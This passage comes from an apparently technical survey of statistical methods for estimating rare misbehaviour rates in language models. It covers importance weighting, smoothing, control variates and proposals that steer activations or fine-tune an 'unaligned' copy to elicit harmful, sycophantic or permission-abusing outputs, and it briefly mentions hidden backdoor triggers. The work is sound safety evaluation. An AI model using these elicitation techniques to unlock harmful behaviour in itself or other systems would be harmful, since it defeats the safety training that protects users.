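| 20% of those with two or fewer attributes | 1.1% | 0.034 | 0.025 |

In the second row, the cap reduces the typical error, including bias, from 1.1 points to about 0.7, because the uncapped estimate is so noisy. But it also halves the average estimate, from 1.1% to 0.5%, and averaging over many logs of this size would not correct that. An evaluator looking for dangerous combinations of circumstances may therefore reasonably prefer the noisier, uncapped estimate.

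For an estimate that divides by n, the bias cannot exceed the mass removed, which is 3 percentage points here. This bound is useful for a behaviour with a rate of 40%, but not for one with a rate of 1%.

### Pareto smoothing

Truncation gives all the largest weights the same value. Pareto smoothing spreads them out along a fitted curve instead:

1. Take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n. For 100,000 samples, M is 948.
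2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. Above a cutoff u, this distribution gives a weight larger than w the probability (1 + k(w − u)/σ)^(−1/k), where σ sets the scale and k the shape.
3. Replace the M weights, in order of size, by evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. The z-th smallest becomes u + (σ/k) · [(1 − (z − ½)/M)^(−k) − 1], or the largest original weight if that is lower.

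Vehtari and colleagues compared the methods on a simple problem with exponential distributions. Smoothing always had a lower error than the raw weights. Truncation did slightly better than smoothing in only one setting, at intermediate sample sizes.

The fitted shape, written k̂, also serves as a warning. A larger k means a heavier tail, with infinite variance from k = 1/2 and no finite mean from k = 1. An earlier version of the paper, by Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), divides the range as follows:

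| k̂ | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Raw, capped and smoothed weights all work well |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | The error of raw weights grows as k̂ approaches 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | Smoothed weights are still useful |
| 0.7 to 1 | Convergence is too slow and error estimates are unreliable |
| 1 or more | The bias can be large at any practical sample size |

The 2024 version lowers the threshold for small samples, recommending a warning when k̂ exceeds 1 − 1/log₁₀ n or 0.7, whichever is smaller. The threshold is therefore 0.5 for 100 samples, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 from about 2,000 upwards. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the 0.7 threshold. Vehtari and colleagues also give a rough minimum sample size of 10^(1/(1−k)), which is 100 for k = 0.5, about 2,200 for k = 0.7 and 10 billion for k = 0.9. At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many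 samples, instead of the usual four times.

These thresholds apply to the weights in the sample, even when theory guarantees a finite variance. In one test, Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a proposal whose weights have an upper limit however many dimensions there are. By 128 dimensions, only a few samples had any noticeable weight, and k̂ rose as the weight became concentrated in them. At 1,024 dimensions, the upper limit was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, too large to matter in practice.

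Our running example is a poor candidate for smoothing. The 948 largest weights in the log take only four or five distinct values, which a smooth curve fits badly. Smoothing would also give different weights to two conversations with the same attributes, depending on an arbitrary ordering. The method suits weights of whole responses better, because a product of many token ratios can take almost any value. The warning from k̂ also depends on the sample containing some of the large weights in the tail. In the earlier example with two bad responses, A and B, nine in ten batches contain no B, and k̂ cannot detect B from the weights in those batches.

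### Even weights and missing cases

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) shows that making weights more even may do little to improve the estimates. Landesberg and Narayan compared five versions of an assistant on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people rate chatbots. Some of their methods reweighted responses logged from one version to estimate the quality of the others. The raw weights had an ESS below 1% of the sample. Replacing them with weights that rise or fall steadily with the judge's score lifted the ESS above 80%, but the resulting estimates put only 47% of pairs of versions in the right order, which is about chance level.

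They attribute this to coverage. For each version, they defined a region containing 90% of its typical responses and found that only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell inside it. They recommend reweighting only when this share is at least 70%.

Part of the explanation may simply be that their procedure makes the weights more equal. It can mix in equal weights, and an optional step, on by default, pulls the weights towards 1 until their variance is at most 1. That step alone guarantees an ESS of at least half the sample size. If all the weights were equal, the ESS would be 100% of the sample size and every version would get the same score, the average of the log.

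They also derive a lower limit for the standard error:

standard error ≥ σ · (α/√(βn)) · √(1 + χ²)

Here α is the share of the target in some region, β is the share of the log there, σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome within the region, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between target and log inside it. For the behaviour that affects 20% of conversations with eight or more attributes, the region has α = 5.5% and β = 0.008%, so the limit is about 1.0 percentage point, close to the actual standard error of 1.1. Landesberg and Narayan describe this limit as a floor that stabilising the weights cannot overcome. Capping lowered the standard error to 0.4 points, but it made the estimate wrong on average, and the floor applies only to weights that keep the estimate right on average.

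### Control variates

Another approach keeps the weights and uses a cheap score g, perhaps from a small judge model, whose average G over the target is known. If the sample happens to have a high average score, its misbehaviour rate is probably too high as well. The *control variate* estimate corrects for this:

μ̂_cv = μ̂ − β(ḡ − G)

where ḡ is the average score in the sample. With any fixed β, the correction is zero on average, so it introduces no bias. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) gives the best coefficient, which in this notation is the covariance of the label and the score divided by the variance of the score. It multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is their correlation. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance and so cuts the standard error by 40%. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025)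 expresses the same gain as a saving of ρ² in human labels, or 64% in this case. With importance weights, what matters is the correlation between the weighted label and the weighted score, which can be lower.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) apply this to conditional rates in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*. They estimate a model's accuracy at each level of one condition, such as the difficulty or length of a question. They have hard-to-obtain labels for some questions and easily obtained signals for all of them. At each level, they correct the accuracy estimate using the difference between the signals' average on the labelled questions and their average on all questions, with coefficients fitted separately for that level.

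The test covered three models on eight benchmarks of 500 questions each, with 50, 100 or 200 labels. The six signals included a judge's score, comparisons with other models and the model's stated confidence. The mean squared error was 5.5 times lower on average than with labels alone, with a range of 2.7 to 11 times. The judge's score by itself reduced the error by a factor of only 1.05, and it made the estimates slightly worse with 50 labels.

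These figures are for accuracy on the 500 questions themselves. Evaluators usually want to know the accuracy on the wider population the questions came from, and the signals give no information about the sampling error from choosing those 500. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the gain for the population cannot exceed 500/200 = 2.5 when 200 questions have labels. They also derived a version for a target that weights the conditions differently from the benchmark, but did not test it.

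*Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, gets its signals from the tested model and other models. Running those models repeatedly gives the signals' averages to any desired precision, so G does not have to come from a larger set of questions.

### Doubly robust estimates

A *doubly robust* estimate starts from a model m(x) that predicts the probability of misbehaviour in conversation x, and uses the weights only to correct its errors:

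μ̂ = (average of m over the target) + (1/n) Σ wᵢ [hᵢ − m(xᵢ)]

where h is the judge's label. In our example m can be a function of the attributes, and its average over the target follows from the known share of each combination.

If the weights are right, a wrong m does not bias the estimate, because the weighted sum subtracts on average exactly what the first term added. If the weights are also wrong, with ŵ in place of w, the bias is the average over the log of

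(ŵ − w) · (r − m)

where r is the true misbehaviour rate for each combination. The product is zero if either factor is, hence the name.

This combines well with truncation. For the behaviour confined to eight or more attributes, capping the weights removed 3% of the target's mass and lowered the estimate by 0.6 points, before rescaling by the sum of the weights. Suppose a predictor built from other data gives these conversations a rate of 15%, when the true rate is 20%, and gives all others zero. The bias then shrinks to 0.15 points (3% × 5 points). The standard error is about 0.36 points, so the typical error is around 0.4, compared with 1.1 for plain weighting. If the predictor instead gives zero everywhere, the bias is 0.6 points again.

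Even with correct weights, a wrong predictor can add variance. With unweighted samples and a coefficient of 1, as in the formula above, this happens when the variance of m exceeds twice its covariance with the label. This may explain why two existing methods did worse than labels alone in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. One of them, with a relative efficiency of 0.62, subtracts the judge's raw score with the coefficient fixed at 1. Fitting the coefficient avoids most of this problem.

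Bias returns if the evaluator fits m to the same samples that supply the corrections. If m fits every label exactly, all the residuals are zero and the estimate is just m's uncorrected prediction for the target. *Cross-fitting* prevents this by splitting the samples into parts and computing each part's residuals with a predictor trained on the other parts.

Even a perfect predictor based on the attributes may help only a little. If m gave exactly 20% for conversations with eight or more attributes, and the weights were correct, the standard error would fall only from 1.08 to 0.97 points. We can tell from the attributes which conversations are at risk, but not which fifth of them will go wrong, so a larger gain requires a predictor that also uses the response.

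Landesberg and Narayan had expected doubly robust estimates to be the best of the 13 methods they tested, but these estimates ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for a direct method that uses no weights. The direct method generates new responses from each version and scores them with a cheap judge, calibrated on a small set of expensive labels. The weighted correction in doubly robust estimates adds mostly noise when the logged responses poorly cover those the target version would produce. The expensive labels came from GPT-5, so these percentages measure agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

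Because the direct method depends entirely on its predictor, Landesberg and Narayan check the predictor on a few labelled responses from each version. A calibration learned on the base version worked for four of the versions. The fifth was deliberately unhelpful, and its responses were on average 0.31 worse than predicted, an error that the judge's scores alone would not have revealed.

### Exact averaging

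When a model misbehaves in 20% of some group of conversations, a single label from that group is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator can compute that probability, there is no reason to use the random label instead.

Suppose the misbehaviour is a tool call that depends on a single token. The evaluator can run each logged conversation through the model up to that token, read off the probability of the call, and use it in place of the label. This leaves the average of the estimate unchanged and, if the estimate divides by n, cannot increase its variance. If every conversation with eight or more attributes has a 20% chance of the call, the standard error falls from 1.1 to about 0.5 points. The share of logs that give an estimate of zero also falls, from one in five to about one in 2,000, because a log now gives zero only if it has no conversations with eight or more attributes.

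Most behaviours develop over many tokens, which makes exact averaging harder. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) extend it to such cases in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. A *potential* φ is a guess, for any partial response, of how likely the finished response is to show the behaviour. As the model writes, the guess goes up and down until it ends at the true label. Each change depends partly on which token the sampler happened to draw, so the method replaces it by the average change over all possible next tokens:

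μ̂ = φ(start) + average over responses of Σ [ (average φ after the next token) − (φ before it) ]

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed φ. If φ is perfect, every average change is zero and the estimate equals the true rate with no variance. If φ is poor, the variance can be higher than with plain sampling.

The gains are large for exact phrases, such as a forbidden keyword or an unsafe command. At each position in a sampled text, the method computes the probability that the phrase would come next, whether or not it does. Re and colleagues tested 7,647 phrases on GPT-2. With 4,000 samples, the method estimated the frequency to within a relative error of 20% for 80% of the phrases, while plain counting did so for 11%. Among the 3,700 phrases for which they could compare the variances reasonably well, the median variance was 1.2% of that of plain sampling with the same amount of computation.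 No phrase of seven or more tokens appeared in 4 million plain samples. The method still gave estimates for all of these phrases, but there are no plain counts to check them against.

The gains are much smaller for a property of the whole text. Re and colleagues also estimated how often stories from TinyStories-8M, a very small model, fall into each of 64 readability ranges. They started from an existing importance-sampling method and added potentials learned from the samples. The median variance fell by 12%, which reduces the standard error by only 6%. They had generated 6.68 million stories, so the reduction was equivalent to generating about 900,000 more. Judging a whole conversation is probably closer to this case than to counting phrases.

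They also found that exact averaging sometimes increased the variance. When they estimated the KL divergence between two models, plain sampling had lower variance for 1.5% of 4,096 prompts, and for 12.3% of the prompts in one model family. This contradicts a general guarantee from *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*. Where the potential had increased the variance, fitting a coefficient, as with a control variate, brought the median variance slightly below that of plain sampling.

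### Fewer or coarser conditions

An evaluator can also weight by fewer attributes. If only five of the ten are used, the ESS rises from 1,150 to 10,700. In general, the evaluator divides conversations into groups and gives each conversation in group c the weight

w(c) = (share of c in the target) / (share of c in the log)

which is the average of the original weights in that group. The estimate stays correct if, within each group, the misbehaviour rate does not vary with the original weight. Dropping an attribute that has no effect on the behaviour therefore costs nothing. Dropping one that matters can cost a great deal. In the first version of the running example, an attribute raised the rate from 0.1% to 1%, and ignoring it would give 0.28% instead of 0.55%.

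Merging rare groups is a milder option. If all conversations with seven or more attributes form one group, each conversation in it gets a weight of 199 and the ESS rises to about 2,200. Unlike truncation, merging keeps the group's full 17% share of the target. But most of the group's conversations in the log have exactly seven attributes, and they now stand in for those with more. For the behaviour that occurs only with eight or more attributes, the average estimate is 0.31%, even lower than with truncation. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the labels, since it is easy to find a grouping that gives the answer they want.

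### Raking

*Raking* is a survey method for weighting samples when the evaluator knows how common each attribute is in the target but not how common combinations of attributes are. It starts with equal weights and rescales them so that the first attribute has the right share, then does the same for each of the others in turn. Each step slightly changes the shares set earlier, so the procedure cycles through the attributes until all the shares are right.

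Raking solves the problem of redundant attributes. When two attributes always occurred together, multiplying their separate weights gave an estimate of 0.82% instead of 0.55%. Raking gives the correct estimate because raising the first attribute to 50% also raises the second to 50%, so adjusting for the second changes nothing.

Raking keeps the associations between attributes as they are in the log. In the earlier example, the two conflicting attributes should appear together in 25% of the target, but after raking they appear together in 14.6%. Raking raises the ESS from 14% to 29% of the sample, but the estimated rate of a behaviour that requires both attributes is 42% too low.

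When the ten attributes are independent in both the log and the target, raking gives essentially the same weights as before and the same ESS of 1,150. Raking lets the evaluator work with less information about the target, but it does little to reduce degeneracy when the product weights were already correct.

### Regression and poststratification

*Poststratification* estimates the misbehaviour rate separately for each combination of attributes and averages the results by their shares in the target:

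μ̂ = Σ (share of c in the target) · r̂(c)

Ten attributes give 1,024 combinations. Only about eight conversations in the log fall into the 56 combinations with eight or more attributes, so most of these combinations have no data. *Multilevel regression with poststratification* fills the gaps with a regression that predicts the rate from the attributes. The multilevel part lets a combination's estimate depart from the general pattern, but pulls it towards that pattern when the combination has few conversations. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that shrinks estimates for small benchmark subgroups in a similar way.

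If the attributes combine as the regression assumes, it gives a much smaller standard error than weighting. Suppose the misbehaviour rate is 0.1% with no attributes and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each one, so that it averages 1.1% in the target. Weighting gives a standard error of about 0.4 points. A regression in which each attribute adds a fixed amount gives about 0.07 points, because it estimates each effect from the whole log, including the many conversations with only two or three attributes.

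The same regression fails on the behaviour that appears only with eight or more attributes. Its average estimate is 0.02%, with a standard error of about 0.015 percentage points, but the true rate is 1.1%. Weighting has a far larger standard error, but its estimates average to the true rate.

An evaluator may be able to detect the mistake from the log. The regression predicts that about 0.04% of conversations with that many attributes go wrong. A log contains roughly eight such conversations, and in about four logs in five, at least one of them goes wrong. An evaluator who compares predictions with outcomes for these conversations would notice the conflict. In the remaining logs, none of them goes wrong and the regression appears to fit perfectly.

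## Choosing a better distribution to sample from

An evaluator who can draw new samples can change the proposal as well as the weights. The formula behind the variance split of Yang and colleagues shows how good a given proposal is. Let r be its hit rate, meaning the share of its samples that show the behaviour. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence of the target from the proposal, computed among the bad samples only. With n samples, the squared relative error is

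Var(μ̂) / μ² = (1/n) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

The first term is the cost of too few hits, and the second is the cost of uneven weights among them.

If a behaviour has probability 1 in 10,000 and a proposal with a χ² of 1 produces it half the time, the bracket is 1 + 2 = 3, and 500 samples give a relative error of √(3/500), or about 8%. Plain sampling has a χ² of zero because it leaves the distribution unchanged, but its hit rate of 1 in 10,000 makes the first term 9,999. Its relative error with 500 samples is about 450%, and it would need about 1.7 million samples to reach 8%.

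| Proposal | Hit rate | χ² | First term | Second term | Relative error, 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.01% | 0 | 9,999 | 0 | 447% |
| Slightly altered | 5% | 0.2 | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Moderately altered | 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8% |
| Strongly altered | 90% | 20 | 0.1 | 22 | 21% |

The last proposal produces misbehavior in almost every sample, but its estimate is no more precise than that of the proposal that does so in 5% of samples. Raising the hit rate from 50% to 100% with χ² unchanged only lowers the first term from 1 to 0 and halves the second, whereas χ² has no upper limit. In the earlier example with two bad responses, A and B, the hit rate was already 50%, but a χ² of about 124 made the bracketed expression roughly 250.

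The formula also applies when each sample is a whole conversation. In the log with ten shifted attributes, 100,000 conversations gave a standard error of 1.1 percentage points for the behaviour that affects 20% of conversations with eight or more attributes. The evaluator could instead simulate new conversations, half with eight or more attributes and half with fewer, with each half otherwise distributed as in the target. The hit rate would then be 10%, and χ² would be zero because the bad conversations keep their relative frequencies. The bracket in the formula would be 9, so 1,000 conversations would give a relative error of 9.5%, or 0.1 points, which is about a tenth of the log's error with a hundredth as many conversations.

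This depends on guessing where the model misbehaves, but a wrong guess increases the variance only modestly here. If a rare behaviour occurs only in conversations with fewer than eight attributes, the variance is about 1.9 times that of sampling directly from the target.

### Searching for rare inputs

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* divides the work on rare events into studies that fix the prompt and look for rare responses, and studies that fix the output and look for prompts that lead to it. Wu and Hilton (2024) fixed the output. They chose a target token that the model ranks first after only a few of their random prompts, and built two proposal distributions that make such prompts more common.

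The simpler one changes each token's probability independently:

1. Run the model on some prompts. Use gradients to estimate, for each position and each token that could stand there, how much that token would raise the score of the target.
2. Multiply each token's ordinary probability by exp(effect / T), where T is a temperature that sets how far the proposal moves, and rescale so that the probabilities at each position sum to 1.
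3. Draw new prompts, update the estimated effects and repeat.

The weight of a prompt is the product, over positions, of each token's original probability divided by its new one.

This proposal can't represent which tokens go together. If only two ten-token phrases trigger the target and they differ at every position, the best the proposal can do, by symmetry, is give each phrase's token a probability of one half at every position. It then produces one of the two phrases in only 1 of 512 samples, and a mixture of their tokens in the rest.

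The other proposal allows for combinations. It gives a prompt x a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp( s(x) / T )

where s(x) is the score that the model gives the target token after reading the whole prompt. There is no direct way to sample from this distribution, so Wu and Hilton used a Markov chain, which moves from one prompt to the next in small steps. Each step picks a position and proposes a replacement token. The Metropolis–Hastings rule then accepts or rejects the change, in such a way that the chain visits prompts in the right proportions in the long run. The weights are proportional to exp(−s(x)/T), and since the constant of proportionality is unknown, the estimate has to be self-normalised.

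Successive prompts in the chain differ by at most one token, so a thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand independent prompts. The chain may also stay near one kind of trigger for the whole run and never reach another.

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers and on eight distributions of prompts. The targets' true probabilities ranged from about 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, and each method could call the model 65,536 times per estimate. With that many calls, plain sampling would produce an average of 0.7 hits for the most common target and 0.00007 for the rarest.

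They compared importance sampling with *activation extrapolation*, which runs the model on ordinary prompts instead of searching for triggering ones. It fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and estimates the small probability from the tail of that distribution. One version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. With 65,536 prompts, this yields about 4.3 billion artificial activations, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

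Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were more accurate than plain sampling. The measure of error was the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − log(p/p̂) − 1

where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate. It is harsher on underestimates: an estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4.

There are reasons to doubt the details of this ranking. An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first passed all estimates through a fitted curve, a·p̂ᶜ + b, whose constants they chose using the true probabilities of other targets. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. It also finds that importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest targets, which the fitted constant b would have hidden by turning each zero into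 a positive number. The paper also shows that the ranking can change with how heavily over- and underestimates are penalized. Its own method, which works in stages, did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models when the two penalties were roughly equal. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better, because it tends to estimate too high.

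The reference values are also imprecise for very rare targets. They come from four billion samples, which contain only about four hits for a target with probability 1 in a billion, so the relative error is nearly 50%.

Wu and Hilton still saw value in activation extrapolation despite their result. Importance sampling has to find actual examples of the behaviour, and they describe a case where it would fail to, based on the hash function SHA-256. A hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random, and no known search finds inputs with a chosen hash much faster than trial and error. If a model misbehaved only when the first 40 bits of its prompt's hash were all zero, gradients would not help find such prompts, and an importance sampler with a realistic budget would return zero. But someone who understood how the model worked could treat the hash as random and calculate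 the probability as 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 1 in a trillion, without finding a prompt that triggers the behaviour. A model with a deliberately hidden trigger could be a practical example of this.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, and attempts to extend them have had problems even on fairly small models. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) sped up the Markov chain. The original version needs a full forward and backward pass through the model to decide on each proposed change. The new version first uses a light gradient-based test to discard unpromising changes, so the model evaluates only the rest. On the one-layer model, this cut the running time by 16.4% with comparable accuracy. On GPT-2, however, both versions gave estimates far below the truth. Cao and colleagues suspect that the chain rarely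 reached the triggering prompts, which would make the effective sample size tiny, a problem that a faster chain would not fix.

Importance weighting is also hard to apply to conditioned prompts because the weights require the exact probability of each prompt under the target distribution. An evaluator can compute that probability for prompts generated by a random token recipe, but not for prompts written by real users. To study prompts from nurses, for example, an evaluator would need a model of how nurses write, and errors in that model would cause errors in the estimate.

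### Altering the model that writes the responses

When the prompt is fixed, the target distribution is the language model itself, so anyone who has the model's parameters can compute the probabilities. In April 2026, Angell and colleagues used this to estimate how often safety-trained models give harmful responses. Their proposal distribution is the target model with its internal activations shifted in a direction associated with that behaviour, and a single number sets the strength of the shift. They sample from this altered model and use importance weights to correct for the shift, so the estimate still applies to the original model.

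A stronger shift raises the hit rate, but it also moves the altered model further from the target, which raises χ². Angell and colleagues therefore keep the altered model close to the target in two ways.

One is to mix the two models at every token. With a mixing share α, the next token comes from

(1 − α) · altered model + α · target model

so no token's probability can fall below α times its probability under the target. The importance weight therefore can't exceed 1/α per token. The other is *switching*: the altered model writes the first t tokens and the target model writes the rest. After the switch, the two probabilities are equal and their ratio is 1, so only the first t tokens affect the weight. This limits the growth of the weights with response length, and it should suit behaviours that the opening of a response largely settles. If the target model goes back to behaving well after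 the switch, though, the hit rate falls.

### Mixtures

Mixing at every token gives only a loose bound on the weights of long responses. With α = 0.2, the limit of 5 per token becomes 5¹⁰⁰ for a response of 100 tokens. An evaluator can get a much tighter bound by drawing a share α of whole responses from the target model. The proposal's probability for any response is then at least α times the target's, so no weight can exceed 1/α, whatever the response's length.

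In the A-and-B example, suppose the altered model gives B a probability of only 1 in 100 million, compared with 1 in 20,000 under the target. Sampling from the altered model alone gives 2,500 times the variance of plain sampling. If the evaluator takes 10% of responses from the target instead, the variance drops to five times that of plain sampling. The estimate is still bad because B turns up only about once in 200,000 samples. Mixing in the target limits the damage from poor coverage, but it finds a missing kind of failure no faster than plain sampling of the target.

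A better remedy, when available, is to sample from a mixture of altered models that fail in different ways. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that importance sampling from a mixture of distributions is often called *umbrella sampling*. In the original A-and-B example, we could add a second altered model that favours B as strongly as the first favours A, and take half the samples from each model. The mixture then produces A and B with probability 0.25 each. Every bad response gets the weight 0.00005/0.25 = 0.0002, and the bracket in the variance formula falls from about 250 to 1.

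The denominator of the weight has to be the response's probability under the whole mixture. If the evaluator divides by its probability under only the model that wrote it, a B from the first model still gets a weight of 0.05, and the bracket stays at about 250. Computing the correct weight requires scoring each response under every model in the mixture, which takes one extra pass per model but no extra generation.

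### Selecting the settings

Angell and colleagues have three settings to choose: the strength of the shift, the mixing share and the switching point. They use the *cross-entropy method*, an older technique for rare events, which looks for the setting whose distribution is closest to the ideal proposal q* in KL divergence. They can't sample from q*, so they estimate the divergence by importance sampling as well:

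1. Generate responses from altered models with randomly chosen settings.
2. Let the judge label them, and keep the harmful ones with their importance weights.
3. For each candidate setting, compute the weighted average of the log-probability that it gives to those harmful responses.
4. Choose the setting with the highest average.

Step 3 needs only one pass through the model per response, so they can compare many settings without generating new responses. They ran the selection on 10% of the requests and used the chosen proposal for all of them. For every target model, the selected proposal had a lower mean squared error than any of the models altered at fixed strengths that they tested.

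The KL divergence is easier to estimate than the variance, but minimizing it doesn't always select the proposal with the lowest variance. The tampered model that rarely produces B is 3.1 nats from the ideal distribution. A proposal that produces A and B evenly, but misbehaves only 4% of the time, is 3.2 nats away. The cross-entropy method would choose the first, even though its variance is ten times larger. The method also relies on harmful responses from the earlier round. If none of the random settings produced a certain kind of failure, the method has no data favoring a setting that would.

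### How accurate the altered models were

The main test used 313 harmful requests and five models with one to about fourteen billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 responses per request from the altered model, and the resulting estimates mostly agreed with the share of harmful responses among 10,000 plain samples. They also estimated how often two of the models were sycophantic or made up facts, using 20 questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer. Overall, they report that importance sampling matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

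That is a real saving, but matching the accuracy of plain sampling is not a demanding standard for the rarest behaviours in the test. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 plain samples used as a reference yield one hit on average, which gives a relative error of 100%. If importance sampling reaches the same error with 500 to 1,000 samples, the bracket in the variance formula is also about 500 to 1,000. If half the altered model's responses were harmful, χ² would be between about 250 and 500, which is worse than in the A-and-B example. This calculation is rough because the reported saving is averaged over requests with different rates, and because noise in the reference makes importance sampling look less accurate than it is.

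A bigger limitation is that Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful response. This kept 99.5% of requests for Llama-3.2-1B but only 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, or about 56 of 313. This kind of reference can therefore check less of the behaviour of safer models. Leaving out the zeros can also inflate the reference rates for the requests that remain. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful response in 10,000 samples, and when it does, its reference rate is at least 1 in 10,000.

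The smallest estimates lie far outside this range. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful response was 5 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 200 billion. This may be correct, since products of token probabilities can be that small. But the altered model may also have missed the likelier ways for Phi-4 to comply, which would make the estimate too low, as in a batch without B. Plain sampling can't show which is the case. Even if the true rate were 1 in 100,000, two million times higher than the estimate, nine in ten sets of 10,000 samples would contain no harmful response. Estimates this small are best read as "too rare for plain sampling to find" rather than as measured rates.

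All of these responses answered a single message. Angell and colleagues describe how the method would extend to longer interactions, but they did not test it. With a simulated user, the user's turns cancel out of the weight because the same simulator writes them under both the target and the proposal. The weight is still a product over all of the model's turns. A reasoning model raises a similar problem. Even if the judge is given only the final answer, the weight has to include every token of the reasoning before it, since both models assign probabilities to the whole text. Small differences at each token can therefore make the weights degenerate long before the answer begins, unless the proposal switches back to the target early.

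### Training a copy of the model

A shift in activations is a fairly blunt change, and setting one up requires examples of the behaviour. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues instead trained a copy of the target model to serve as the proposal, adjusting its parameters through a small add-on. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, repeats the following steps 300 times:

1. Generate 128 responses from the current copy.
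2. Adjust the copy to raise a *surrogate*, a score that tends to rise as the behaviour becomes more likely, minus a penalty for moving away from the target model.
3. Strengthen the penalty if the effective sample size (ESS) is too low, and weaken it if the ESS is higher than necessary.

They then freeze the copy, draw fresh responses from it and weight them in the usual way.

The surrogate replaces the judge's label during training because the label is almost always zero at first, which gives the copy nothing to learn from. If the behaviour is producing a certain word, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that word over all positions, which the copy can raise even before it has ever produced the word. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest a surrogate that rewards the delete command alone. This would also favour deletion attempts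 made without the permissions, which wastes samples but does little other harm. A surrogate that is too narrow is worse, because it leaves some kinds of failure with very little probability under the copy, and no penalty can restore it.

A small test of this estimated the probability of related events using a copy of the model trained to produce one word. The error was lowest for the event the copy had been trained on. It rose when other words also counted as hits, and when the event required additional words.

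The penalty is the KL divergence of the copy from the target, summed over the tokens of each response. It compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every token, so it gives detailed feedback even in a batch with no hits. Two alternatives did badly in single-event tests. When Yang and colleagues computed a penalty on responses from the target model, those responses almost never showed the behaviour, and the copy concentrated on a few ways of producing it. When they applied the penalty only to hits, nothing restrained the copy early in training, before any hits had occurred.

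The ESS target starts at 0.5% of the batch, which permits large changes. Once at least 10% of responses are hits, the target becomes 10% of the hits, which corresponds to a χ² of 9. If 30% of responses are hits, the bracket is about 32, and 128 responses should give a relative error of about 50%.

### Results on very rare events

The test covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. For 246 of the events, a particular token had to appear within 10, 30 or 50 tokens. For another 63, the profanity score from a simple word-based classifier had to exceed a threshold, and the remaining 10 required three tokens together. Some of the single-token events had a probability of about 1 in a billion.

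Checking such estimates would normally take about 100 billion plain samples. Yang and colleagues instead obtained their reference values for the token events by averaging exactly over the next token at each position. With about a million responses, this gave a relative standard error of 0.74% for the rarest 50-token event, making the references much more reliable than those in the earlier studies. These events don't need a trained proposal, because the reference method already estimates them well, but they stand in for behaviours that can't be estimated this way.

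Yang and colleagues counted how many samples each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. For single tokens with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the trained copy of GPT-2 Small needed about 350 responses of 10 tokens, while plain sampling needed 87 million. For responses of 50 tokens, the trained copy needed about 1,100 and plain sampling needed 92 million.

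Training takes most of the computation. At 10 tokens, training one copy took 213 seconds on a single processor, while generating the 350 responses took about two seconds. Even with training included, the average saving in computation in this range was more than 800-fold at each of the three lengths, for every level of accuracy tested.

The estimates are still rough. With 128 responses per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for the rarest events averaged about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 15. For a true rate of 1 in 100 million, one estimate in twenty would fall outside the range from 1 in 1.5 billion to 1 in 7 million. That is precise enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 million from one of 1 in 10,000, but not to detect whether a new version of a model has halved the risk. The errors are also larger than one would expect from the ESS target of 10%, which suggests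 that the weights were less even than they appeared during training.

The saving is smaller for more complicated events and for more common ones. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Small producing three words in a fixed order within 10 tokens, where 95% of estimates must again be within a factor of ten.

| Probability of the event | Plain samples needed | Samples from the trained copy | Saving in samples | Saving in computation, with training |
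|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 12× | 0.02× |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 113× | 0.4× |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 388× | 1.4× |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |

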